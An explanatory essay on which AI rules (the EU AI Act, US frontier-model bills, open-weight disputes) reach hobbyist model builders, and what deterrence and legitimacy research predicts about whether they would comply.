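# What deterrence and compliance research predicts about rule-following by hobbyist AI builders

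## Who hobbyist AI builders are and which rules reach them

Hobbyist AI builders are people who train, modify or publish artificial intelligence (AI) models outside a job or institution, mostly without pay. They work on their own or rented computers, and many share their models on repositories such as Hugging Face and Civitai, where others can download them. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to regulate AI models, and some legislators and campaigners want much stricter rules. Whether hobbyists would obey is in part a question for criminology and related fields. Researchers in these fields have studied for decades how far fear of punishment deters people, when people obey an authority because they consider it legitimate, and when a rule makes them more defiant. Very little of this work concerns AI, so a forecast has to rely on the observed behaviour of similar groups, such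 as drone pilots and volunteer software developers. It also has to start from the law, because most of the rules now in force or under discussion barely apply to hobbyists.

### Running, modifying, publishing, training

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers. These numbers, called weights or parameters, determine how the model turns an input into an output, and training adjusts them. The leading American laboratories have traditionally kept their weights private and sold access to models on their own servers, as Vagle explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, according to Masnick in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). People can run smaller open-weight models on their own computers and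 larger ones on cloud machines.

Rules treat four acts differently. One is running a model, which means loading its weights and using them. Someone who has the file can do this at home without an account or permission, and without anyone else knowing.

Modifying a model usually means fine-tuning it, which is further training to change what it does, at a fraction of the original cost. A hobbyist might train a language model to write like a particular author or to stop refusing certain requests. Hobbyists also connect models to other software, such as a program that lets the model search the web. European law calls the result an AI system, as distinct from the model inside it.

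Publishing means putting the weights where others can download them, usually on a repository. This makes the hobbyist visible and dependent on a company that can take the file down. Training from scratch means starting from random numbers instead of somebody else's weights, and is by far the most expensive of the four.

The expense matters because regulators have mostly set their thresholds in compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run takes. A common rule of thumb for language models estimates compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. By this rule, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations. A hobbyist who fine-tunes that model on 10 million tokens, roughly a hundred novels, uses about 5 × 10¹⁷, or one part in 1.5 million. A good home graphics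 card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second can do this in under an hour and a half.

Developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, as Khawam observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). They can still switch off a hosted model, as an incident Khawam recounts shows. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export two of them, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. It could not have done that to copies people had downloaded to their own computers. Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a firm or service that the activity depends on, such as a chip maker or a hosting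 site, and on which the law can place a duty.

### Individuals under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and, as written, covers hobbyists. SpringLex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the Act's definition of a provider, which includes any natural person who develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the market under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge", so a student who uploads a model for free can be a provider.

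Providers of general-purpose models have had four main duties since 2 August 2025. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to those who build the model into their own products, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires that summary to be "sufficiently detailed" and to follow a template from the AI Office, the Commission's unit for such models.

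Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties but still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption requires them to release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it, and to publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. It doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones (full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

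A hobbyist can easily lose the exemption by accident. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission's guidelines disqualify a model if its licence restricts it to non-commercial or research use, or requires a further licence above some number of users. A hobbyist who forbids commercial use on principle therefore has more paperwork than one who permits everything. The Act is more lenient about monetisation, since under a recital reproduced by another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, posting in an open repository does not in itself count as monetisation.

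These rules apply only to models above a size that home builders seldom reach. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A small model that someone trains from scratch at home is well below that threshold. Epoch AI, a research group, counted at least 201 models above it and another 126 that may be, according to the technology news site The Stack.

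The rules are looser still for people who modify a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, namely when the modification takes more than one third of the original model's training compute. If a modifier can neither find nor estimate that figure, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for any other, according to the law firm Freshfields. Since a model trained with less than 10²³ operations is not general-purpose, nobody can become a provider by fine-tuning with less than about 3.3 × 10²² operations. The hobbyist with the hundred novels is below that threshold by a factor of nearly 70,000. The guidelines (European Commission, 2025) offer two methods of estimating compute, from the hardware or from the model's architecture, but few hobbyists will need either.

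The EU AI Act places no duties on people who use AI systems, including models they run themselves, in a purely personal, non-professional activity. It also exempts people from most duties when they give away a complete AI system under an open-source licence. This is one of four open-source exemptions that Linux Foundation Europe lists in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*. The exemption does not cover high-risk systems or practices that the Act prohibits, which since December 2026 include "nudification" apps.

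Hobbyists who pool their resources are the most exposed to legal duties. Freshfields reports that when several parties develop a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the collaborative itself. A volunteer who organises a large community training run could therefore have duties that no other member has.

### Three American bills

The United States has no comparable federal law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate developers of frontier (the most capable) models. Both apply a revenue test only to "large" frontier developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In principle, a frontier developer with no money would still have some duties, though in practice nobody trains a frontier model without money.

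In Congress, the FRONTIER Act shows most exactly where a line might fall. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it with Representative Lori Trahan in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. In the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the European figure. (The bill prints the number as "10✖26", which can hardly mean anything else.) The heavier duties fall on two classes of company:

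| Class | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large frontier developer | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion | publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion | also undergo assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

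Frontier developers of any size would have to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, so extending the bill towards hobbyists would take a new vote in Congress. In a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, one supporter, Representative Scott Franklin, described the bill's target as "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models.

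If a company publishes the weights of a model above the bill's compute threshold, a lawyer could argue that a hobbyist who fine-tunes it has trained a frontier model. The bill counts operations from both the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and it does not define the "entity" that can be a developer. The more natural reading is that the developer must have supplied the compute, and the sponsors clearly did not have home users in mind, but a sentence settling the point would still be useful.

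By early December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte's formal backing. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced a rival bill, the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released a discussion draft of another, the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All of them would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which amounts to licensing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider SAFE the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and let the regulator limit how fast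 capabilities grow. Most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months.

SAFE and MONITOR would probably not cover hobbyists, but this is less certain than for the July FRONTIER text because the available descriptions of the two bills give aims rather than thresholds. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE sponsors' announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, refers to "frontier labs". Schiff's news release on MONITOR, carried by Targeted News Service, promises oversight of "the most advanced" development.

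If the three bills become law as their sponsors describe them, they will bind only large developers and will affect hobbyists through which models they can download. The July FRONTIER text lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Under MONITOR, the regulator could refuse approval. Under SAFE, a developer that gave its weights away might be liable for what other people's copies did, which is a good reason to keep the weights private. If any of these provisions prevents a release, hobbyists can't download the model, even though they have broken no rule.

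### The dispute over open weights

A dispute in the summer of 2026 was more relevant to hobbyists. According to Masnick, the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models, mainly because of concern about Chinese ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs) after claims that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was derived from Anthropic's Fable 5. Masnick doubts the claim because Fable 5 had been available only briefly.

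Nvidia, the chip maker, organised an open letter defending open weights, arguing that they sustain competition and keep customers from being locked in to one supplier. OpenAI and Google signed some days late. Anthropic did not sign. It said it opposed a ban, but Masnick accuses it of wanting to prohibit everything that makes open-weight models good. Masnick is a committed opponent of restrictions and the piece is a polemic, but it makes a practical argument worth considering, that an American ban would leave the wider open ecosystem to grow on non-American tools.

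This dispute matters more to hobbyists than the three bills do. A ban on hosting or using Chinese open-weight models could make an ordinary download an offence, or at least close its usual source, though copies already on home computers would still work. A licensing requirement for publishing weights would also apply to individuals, unless its drafters set a threshold that exempted them. Vagle considers it unclear whether American courts would treat weights as speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections regardless.

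### Bans and treaties

Some proposals would go further than licensing. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, drafted an international agreement with the same aim. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require anyone who owns more than sixteen Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, or the equivalent, to put them under monitoring. It would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence nearer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

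The compute limits look remote from a spare bedroom. On the home graphics card assumed earlier, the various lines would take this long to reach:

| Line | Operations | Time on one card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest point at which a modifier becomes a provider in the EU | 3.3 × 10²² | 11 years |
| General-purpose model in the EU | 10²³ | 32 years |
| Ban on training in MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ | 320 years |
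| Frontier model in the July FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | 32,000 years |

If a rented chip four times as fast costs $3 an hour, 10²³ operations would cost about $200,000, which a determined group could raise. The ban on research, however, applies regardless of how much computation is used. A better training method may need only a good idea and a modest computer, and an individual could write it up and post it in an evening.

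So the rules differ in what they would demand of hobbyists. Where the law binds a company upstream, hobbyists have nothing to obey, and the law's effect depends on whether they do without the missing model or get it elsewhere. A ban on certain downloads, a licence requirement for publishing or a limit on research would need the cooperation of hobbyists, whom officials can seldom observe.

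## Certainty, severity and speed of punishment: what deters

Fear of punishment can make people obey a rule even where officials seldom observe them, if they think the risk is high enough or the penalty bad enough. Since the eighteenth century, deterrence theorists have distinguished three properties of punishment. Certainty is the probability that the authorities catch and punish a rule-breaker, severity is how harsh the punishment is for that person, and celerity is how soon it follows the violation. A legislator who wants hobbyists to comply can try to increase any of the three. Severity is the easiest to increase, because it only requires writing a larger penalty into the statute, but it has the weakest evidence behind it.

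### Becker's model

The economist Gary Becker put the theory into mathematical form in 1968. Mendes and McDonald, in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, give his model as O = O(p, f, u). The number of offences, O, depends on the probability of conviction p, the punishment f, and social and economic conditions u. For one person facing one decision, the simplest version is a comparison. The person offends if

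b > p × f

where b is the benefit of the offence and p × f is the expected penalty.

In an invented case, a hobbyist has fine-tuned a model that the law forbids anyone to publish. Posting it would bring her thanks, some reputation and the pleasure of seeing people use it, which together are worth $500 to her. The fine is $20,000. She thinks there is a 2% chance that the authorities will trace the upload to her and, if they do, a 50% chance that they will fine her. So p is 1%, the expected penalty is $200, and she publishes. If legislators multiply the fine by ten, the expected penalty becomes 1% of $200,000, or $2,000, and she doesn't publish. If they instead leave the fine alone and pay for enough investigators to trace 20% of uploads, the expected penalty becomes 10% of $20,000, which is also $2,000, and again she doesn't publish.

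The economist Gordon Tullock thought the choice between certainty and severity of punishment was unimportant. *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* quotes him asking why a criminal should care whether he faces a one in 100 chance of a year in prison or a one in 1,000 chance of ten years, since the expected sentence is the same.

In Becker's model, someone who dislikes risk will find a 1% chance of losing $200,000 worse than a 10% chance of losing $20,000, though the average loss is the same, and someone who enjoys risk will find it less bad. When researchers found that certainty deterred criminals more than severity did, many inferred that criminals like risk. Hobbyists with salaries and mortgages probably don't, so by Becker's reasoning a huge fine should deter them more than it deters criminals. But a court can't collect $200,000 from someone who has $30,000, so beyond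 some point a larger fine adds little deterrence.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin observes in *Deterrence* that speed has been studied far less than certainty or severity, partly because it is hard to measure. Its effect is ambiguous even in theory, because people gain by paying a fine late but may reasonably want to get a prison term over with. In Becker's framework the gain from delay is small. At 5% interest, a $20,000 fine due in two years costs about $18,100 today. The social psychologist Tom Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, nevertheless ranks speed second, behind certainty and ahead of severity.

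### Five tests of harsher penalties

If Tullock were right, raising a penalty would deter people as reliably as raising the chance of detection. Nagin considers most older research on imprisonment useless for settling this, and relies on five studies he finds convincing.

Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial of ways to make people pay court-ordered fines. An imminent threat of jail was a powerful incentive, even when the jail term was short, and the researchers called the effect "the miracle of the cells". People in the groups threatened with jail would very likely go there if they didn't pay, so the trial combined a mild penalty with high certainty.

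Helland and Tabarrok studied California's three-strikes law, which threatened people with 25 years or more in prison for a third serious or violent felony. They compared people who had two such convictions, or "strikes", with people who had one and had stood trial for a second but were convicted of an offence that did not count as a strike. The groups were similar in age, race and time already spent in prison. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among those with two strikes, a real but modest effect for so drastic a threat. They calculated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than preventing those crimes was worth.

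The other three studies found no deterrent effect. Under Project Exile in Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took over gun cases against people with felony records, who then faced much longer sentences than state law provided. Raphael and Ludwig compared adult with juvenile homicide arrests in Richmond, and the city's gun homicides with those in cities that had similar earlier trends. The longer sentences made no apparent difference.

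Penalties jump when an offender legally becomes an adult. Lee and McCrary searched individual crime histories from Florida for a sudden fall in offending at the eighteenth birthday and found a tiny one, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hjalmarsson used a national American survey to test whether young men notice the change in penalties. When they reached the age of majority, their estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points on average, but she found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

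Nagin explains the pattern by comparing two curves of crime rate against sentence length. Both start at the same crime rate with no sentence and meet again at the current sentence length. The first is a straight line, so each added year prevents as much crime as the last. The second drops steeply and then flattens, so adding a year to an already long sentence prevents very little. He thinks the evidence fits the second curve. If fines work the same way, which none of the five studies tested, a first credible penalty of a few hundred dollars might influence hobbyists more than an increase from $20,000 to $200,000.

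### The chance of detection

The usual conclusion from such research is that the certainty of punishment deters people and its severity doesn't. Nagin narrows this to the certainty of apprehension, because almost all the evidence concerns the first of the several probabilities that make up certainty: that the police catch the offender, that prosecutors then bring a case, that a court convicts and that it imposes a penalty. Hjalmarsson's result is consistent with this. The young men she studied expected courts to treat them more harshly after their birthday, but had no particular reason to think that the police would catch them more often.

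Part of the explanation lies in informal sanctions, the costs that other people impose. An arrest can cost someone a job or a circle of friends even if the court later does very little, an effect that the criminologists Williams and Hawkins called "fear of arrest". Suppose the hobbyist in the example would lose $10,000 of work if her name came out. She would pay that whenever the authorities traced her, whether or not they went on to fine her, and the two reforms are no longer equal:

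| | Informal cost | Expected fine | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original rule | 2% of $10,000 = $200 | 1% of $20,000 = $200 | $400 |
| Tenfold fine | 2% of $10,000 = $200 | 1% of $200,000 = $2,000 | $2,200 |
| Tenfold detection | 20% of $10,000 = $2,000 | 10% of $20,000 = $2,000 | $4,000 |

The advantage of detection disappears if the people around her think the rule is silly and admire her for breaking it.

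Evidence that detection matters comes mainly from sudden changes in policing. After German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while crimes like fraud were less affected. During terrorism alerts in Washington in 2002 and 2003, police presence around the National Mall rose by perhaps half, and crime there fell. In a randomised experiment by Sherman and Weisburd, crime hot spots received, on average, twice the usual patrols, and calls to the police about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

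Nagin believes that police deter crime mostly as sentinels, whose presence discourages crimes before they happen. He finds much less evidence that they deter by catching people afterwards. Studies of rapid response to emergency calls found no increase in arrests, probably because most people call well after the offender has left.

This makes AI models hard to police in the same way. Nobody patrols a home computer, so a hobbyist who fine-tunes a forbidden model in private is more like the Danish fraudster than the Danish robber. A repository that screens uploads is the nearest equivalent of a police patrol, but it can deter only people who want to publish there. An agency that hears about a model three weeks later is doing the work of a detective rather than a patrol officer.

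### The case for severity

Mendes and McDonald think researchers have dismissed severity as a deterrent because of a statistical mistake. Becker's theory multiplies the chance of arrest, the chance of conviction after arrest and the length of the sentence. With chances of 40% and 50% and a ten-year sentence, the expected punishment is 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2 years in prison. If any of the three is zero, so is the expected punishment. Yet many studies add arrests, convictions and sentences as separate terms in their equations. Mendes and McDonald argue that such an equation tests whether prison deters crime regardless of whether the prisoners were guilty, an effect nobody should expect.

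Mendes and McDonald surveyed 39 analyses in 33 published studies. Severity mattered in almost none of the analyses that treated certainty and severity as separate, additive terms, but it did in 15 of the 24 that multiplied them together. They then reanalysed figures from 1970 for 31 or 32 American states, depending on the crime. Decker and Kohfeld had earlier concluded from these figures that time served made no difference. Mendes and McDonald replaced the separate terms with the expected time in prison per offence, which was about 1.8 months for a robbery, six days for a burglary and three days for a larceny (theft without force or break-in). All three crimes were rarer where the expected time was longer.

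Mendes and McDonald are clearly right that deterrence requires some penalty. Certain detection with no consequences would deter hardly anyone except people who fear exposure, and Nagin draws the same lesson from the fine-payment trial. But their evidence gives much less guidance on whether to increase a penalty that is already heavy. The product of certainty and severity can predict crime even if only one of them matters. When Mendes and McDonald let the factors carry different weights, severity had an effect on robbery and burglary but none on larceny, though they suspect that expected penalties for larceny varied too little between states to tell.

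Comparing states also makes it hard to isolate deterrence. High crime may change how a state punishes people, for instance by filling its prisons, and long sentences reduce crime by keeping offenders locked up even if they deter nobody. Nagin faults the early state comparisons for both problems. Mendes and McDonald checked for a narrower problem, that the number of offences appears on both sides of their equation, and their result held. The studies of Project Exile and the age of majority come much closer to isolating the effect of the threat itself, so they deserve more weight. A rule for hobbyists needs some penalty, but there is little reason to expect a ruinous penalty to work better than an unpleasant one.

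### How people judge the risk

The probability of punishment in Becker's formula is a person's own estimate, which can be badly wrong. Tyler emphasises that people respond to the risk they perceive, and that enforcement generally relies on their overestimating it. They may know just as little about penalties. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) attributes the weakness of severity partly to the fact that "criminals know little about the sanctions for specific crimes", and a hobbyist who has never heard of a fine will likewise not notice when it goes up.

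Even perceived risk predicts behaviour rather poorly. In one study of drug laws that Tyler cites, differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. Tyler also cites the criminologist Paternoster's suggestion that a risk has little or no effect until people put it at around 30%. If that is roughly right, the hobbyist in the example would also ignore the tenfold rise in detection, because her chance of a fine would still be only 10%. Raising certainty may be the better approach, but an agency would have to raise it a lot, and few agencies have the staff to do that.

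People learn about their risk of getting caught partly from experience. Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders*, modelled this as Bayesian learning, in which a person starts with an estimate and revises it as evidence comes in. They found that an arrest raised an offender's perceived chance of getting caught by 6.3 percent, compared with committing the same crime without being arrested. Experienced offenders reacted less to an arrest than beginners did. An arrest for a violent crime also raised the perceived risk of crimes committed for money, though perhaps by slightly less. Offenders who got away with a crime lowered their estimates, according to Reclaiming Futures' *Deterrence*, a summary of this research.

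A hobbyist's own experience can change how likely she thinks she is to be caught. Suppose she starts by putting the risk at 10%, with as much confidence as if she had seen the authorities trace one of ten forbidden uploads. If they trace her own first upload, her estimate rises to two in 11, or 18%. If she instead makes 40 uploads without trouble, it falls to one in 50, or 2%. If they then trace her next upload, it rises only to two in 51, about 4%.

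A hobbyist may be able to learn whether a rule is enforced without uploading anything. On a public repository, everyone can see which forbidden models have stayed up for months, and each one suggests that nobody is enforcing the rule. Burglars seldom see so clearly how often other burglars go unpunished. Enforcement in the first weeks of a new rule should therefore have more effect than the same effort a year later, when many hobbyists will have already decided whether the rule is enforced.

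### Street offenders and hobbyists

Most of this research is about people who have little in common with hobbyist AI builders. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015) reports on 1,354 young offenders from Philadelphia and Phoenix, nearly all guilty of felonies. They were 16 on average when they joined the study, and 87% spent some time in an institution over the next seven years. Those sent to an institution later averaged 1.2 arrests a year, compared with 0.63 for those on probation, but the difference essentially vanished once the researchers compared offenders with similar backgrounds. Longer stays did not reduce reoffending either, but reoffending depended strongly on how certain the young people were that the police would arrest them.

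The numbers should not be applied to hobbyist AI builders, because the 6.3% revision after an arrest, the 20% fall under three strikes and the returns to extra patrols all come from particular offenders and particular streets. The broader patterns are more likely to apply. Increases in severity deter less and less, and people learn from violations that go unpunished, and neither pattern requires the offender to be young or violent.

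Hobbyists might be easier to deter in some respects. Many have careers that exposure could damage, and preparing a model for release takes hours of deliberate work, which leaves time to reconsider. Tyler notes that deterrence works on economically motivated crimes such as burglary and fails on crimes committed in the heat of the moment. Publishing a model for free fits neither description. It is deliberate, but a hobbyist who does it for pleasure or on principle may not weigh the consequences as a burglar does, and publishing a model is much easier to conceal than a burglary.

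### Police action against attacks for hire

Online rule-breaking is a closer comparison. A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks to people without technical skill, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock opponents out of online games, and many wrongly believe this is legal. Police mostly pursue the sellers.

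*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) measured how the number of attacks changed after police action. It used five years of records from decoy machines that detect a common type of attack, and the running totals that booters display on their own websites. It modelled the normal trend and seasonal pattern for June 2016 to April 2019 and looked for periods when attacks were clearly below the expected level. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used similar methods to study a larger operation that began in December 2022.

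| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | How long it lasted | Measured by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter market, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Court sentences a man over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Police close Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
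| Court sentences a creator of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| FBI seizes 15 web domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | 6 weeks at most | Vu and colleagues |
| Police seize 13 more domains, May 2023 | no significant change | – | Vu and colleagues |

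These figures probably overstate the effect of police action. Collier and colleagues found the dips first and then matched them to events in the news, so they could have mistaken coincidences for effects. The October 2018 dip overlapped with other disruptions, and the response to court cases varied so much between countries that they see no consistent effect of sentencing. Attacks often decline around Christmas anyway, and Vu and colleagues treat their December 2022 estimate as an upper bound.

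Of the 48 booters that police took down in December 2022, 25 came back, typically within a day, and all those taken down in May 2023 came back too. The reopened sites had lost 80% to 90% of their visitors, yet the number of attacks recovered, possibly because customers had found other sellers. Users of HackForums had also become more afraid of arrest than they had been five years earlier. Deterrence theory has trouble explaining why attacks recovered when perceived risk had risen in at least one community of potential customers. Vu and colleagues suspect that most customers were no longer using the forum.

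Seizing a booter's website interrupts the service for a day or so. Taking down forbidden AI models would probably achieve even less, since people would keep the copies they had already downloaded.

Inconvenience sometimes deterred people more than threats did. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to earlier research that Collier and colleagues cite. Nobody had threatened those customers. This applies only partly to hobbyists, who mostly give their models away and have no payments to block, but an extra step before a download could deter less committed users.

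The cheapest measure was an advertising campaign. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts warning people in the country who searched for booters that attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had been growing through 2017, with a slope of 3.2 on Collier and colleagues' index, but the slope fell to −0.1 during the campaign. The American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8 over the same period. Attacks on British targets began growing again within a few months of the last advert.

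Police elsewhere in Europe copied the idea. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) tested seven campaigns from 2021 and 2022 by comparing changes across countries. Vu and colleagues describe the short-term effects of these later adverts as mixed.

Collier and colleagues think the British adverts worked by correcting newcomers' impression that booting was harmless and more or less legal, rather than by making them recalculate their risks. In a separate experiment by Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon, adverts with a social message drew more engagement than those with a deterrent one. This is consistent with that explanation, but engaging with an advert doesn't mean giving up attacks. Informing people might also work for AI rules that most hobbyists have never heard of. A notice on a repository's upload page would cost almost nothing, though it wouldn't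 sway people who know the rule and reject it.

### Sweden's file-sharing law

In April 2009 Sweden suddenly raised the risk of being caught for illegal file sharing, which huge numbers of people were doing on home computers. Under the new law, a copyright holder with evidence against an internet address could ask a court to make the internet provider name the customer behind it. The court would do so only if the person had uploaded material or downloaded a great deal. But BitTorrent, the most popular file-sharing system, makes everyone who downloads a file upload parts of it too, so most file sharers could be identified under the law.

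Swedish internet traffic fell by 40% overnight. *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010) used the fall in total traffic to measure the fall in piracy, with Norway and Finland as comparisons. The published version of the study, *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014), estimated that traffic fell by 16% over the first six months and found that music sales rose by 36%. Both effects had almost disappeared after six months, which Adermon and Liang attribute to weak enforcement.

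Enforcement was weak. By October 2010 copyright holders had brought only a few cases, every order to name a customer was under appeal, and no court had convicted anyone under the law. Several internet providers had announced they would destroy the records linking IP addresses to customers. Adermon and Liang think it plausible that people reassessed the risk, lost their initial fear and went back to sharing. Tyler describes the same sequence in a crackdown on drunk driving, where publicity reduced offences until drivers realised the police were still unlikely to catch them.

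Some of the initial drop in file sharing may have been due to the trial of the operators of The Pirate Bay, the best-known file-sharing site, rather than to the law. The trial took place in the weeks around the law's introduction, and a court found the operators guilty on 17 April. Many people stopped sharing files for a while even though the law was deeply unpopular. In June the Pirate Party, which campaigned on this single issue, won 7% of the Swedish vote for the European Parliament.

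Of the cases here, this is the closest to a ban on downloading certain AI models. It suggests such a ban could have a large effect at first, even among people who resent it, but that the effect would fade within months unless the authorities visibly caught someone. In the 2010 figures, though, digital music sales stayed up after traffic had recovered, and Adermon and Liang took this as a sign that better legal services might do more for the music industry than tougher law. A permitted model that does nearly the same job as a forbidden one could similarly influence hobbyists, because it reduces the benefit of breaking the rule whether or not anyone enforces it.

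## Why people obey unwatched rules, and when rules provoke defiance

Fear of getting caught explains only a small part of why people obey the law. The other reasons matter most when punishment is unlikely, as it is for someone training a model at home. People may obey because they think the authority has the right to make the rule, or because of what people around them do and approve of. A rule can also annoy people so much that they do the forbidden thing more often than before.

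### Tyler's Chicago study

The best-known evidence on obedience comes from a survey in Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). In 1984 interviewers telephoned 1,575 randomly chosen Chicago residents and asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, and what they thought of the police and courts. A year later the interviewers spoke to 804 of them again, so Tyler could check whether people who now thought better of the authorities also obeyed the law more than before.

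In *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler recounts comparing three influences on obedience. People's own sense of right and wrong had the strongest effect, followed by legitimacy (the belief that an authority is entitled to obedience) and then the perceived risk of punishment. Tyler also reports that almost all Americans agree they should obey the law even when they think it is wrong.

Morality probably won't do much to make people follow rules on AI models. Tyler lists copying software among the illegal acts that part of the American public doesn't consider wrong, and fine-tuning a model for fun must seem even more innocent. Legislators can't easily change people's morals, but they may be able to influence whether people see the law as legitimate.

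In Tyler's theory, authorities gain legitimacy mainly through procedural justice, which means making decisions fairly whether or not people like the result. People want a chance to give their side, neutral decisions based on facts and consistent rules, respectful treatment, and officials who are honest and take their needs into account. In Chicago's traffic courts, for example, judges often dismissed the case of any driver who turned up in person, reasoning that the trip was punishment enough. Tyler consistently found these drivers angry, even though they left without a fine or a record, because they had wanted to present their evidence and hear a decision.

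Few hobbyists will meet an AI regulator, but according to Tyler, people also judge authorities by how they see others treated. Hobbyists can also see how officials make a rule and whether it is consistent. They could easily find it arbitrary that the European guideline denies the open-source exemption to models whose licences forbid commercial use.

Hamilton (1991), in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, a mostly admiring review of Tyler's book, warns that the book's statistical models are theories and that other models might fit the data equally well. The results that depend on following people over time are valuable but need replication, since only 291 people in the second round had dealt with the police or courts on a matter where they had something at stake. Hamilton also wonders how far fair procedure can make up for bad outcomes. Revolutionary leaders complain about who gets what, and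 citizens who are short of food may not be placated by being free to complain. A good consultation might reconcile hobbyists to filling in a form, but it might not reconcile them to giving up the hobby.

### Does fair treatment cause obedience?

Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, accept that people who think the police are fair tend to obey the law more, but see little evidence that the fairness causes the obedience. In their view, people form their opinions of the police over a lifetime, from history, culture, neighbourhood and family, not just from a few encounters with officers. For example, growing up among people who respect the police might lead a woman both to keep to the speed limit and to think well of an officer who stops her, regardless of the officer's manners. *The limits of procedural justice* likewise finds little evidence that efforts to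 police more fairly will substantially improve public cooperation.

*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in 40 crime hot spots in each of three American cities. The researchers randomly assigned each hot spot either to officers who had taken a five-day course in procedural justice or to officers who had not. Observers who didn't know which officers had taken the course rode along on their shifts and found that the trained officers treated people more fairly. The trained officers also made far fewer arrests, and crime in their hot spots fell by 14% relative to the others. However, residents there did not see the police as significantly more legitimate.

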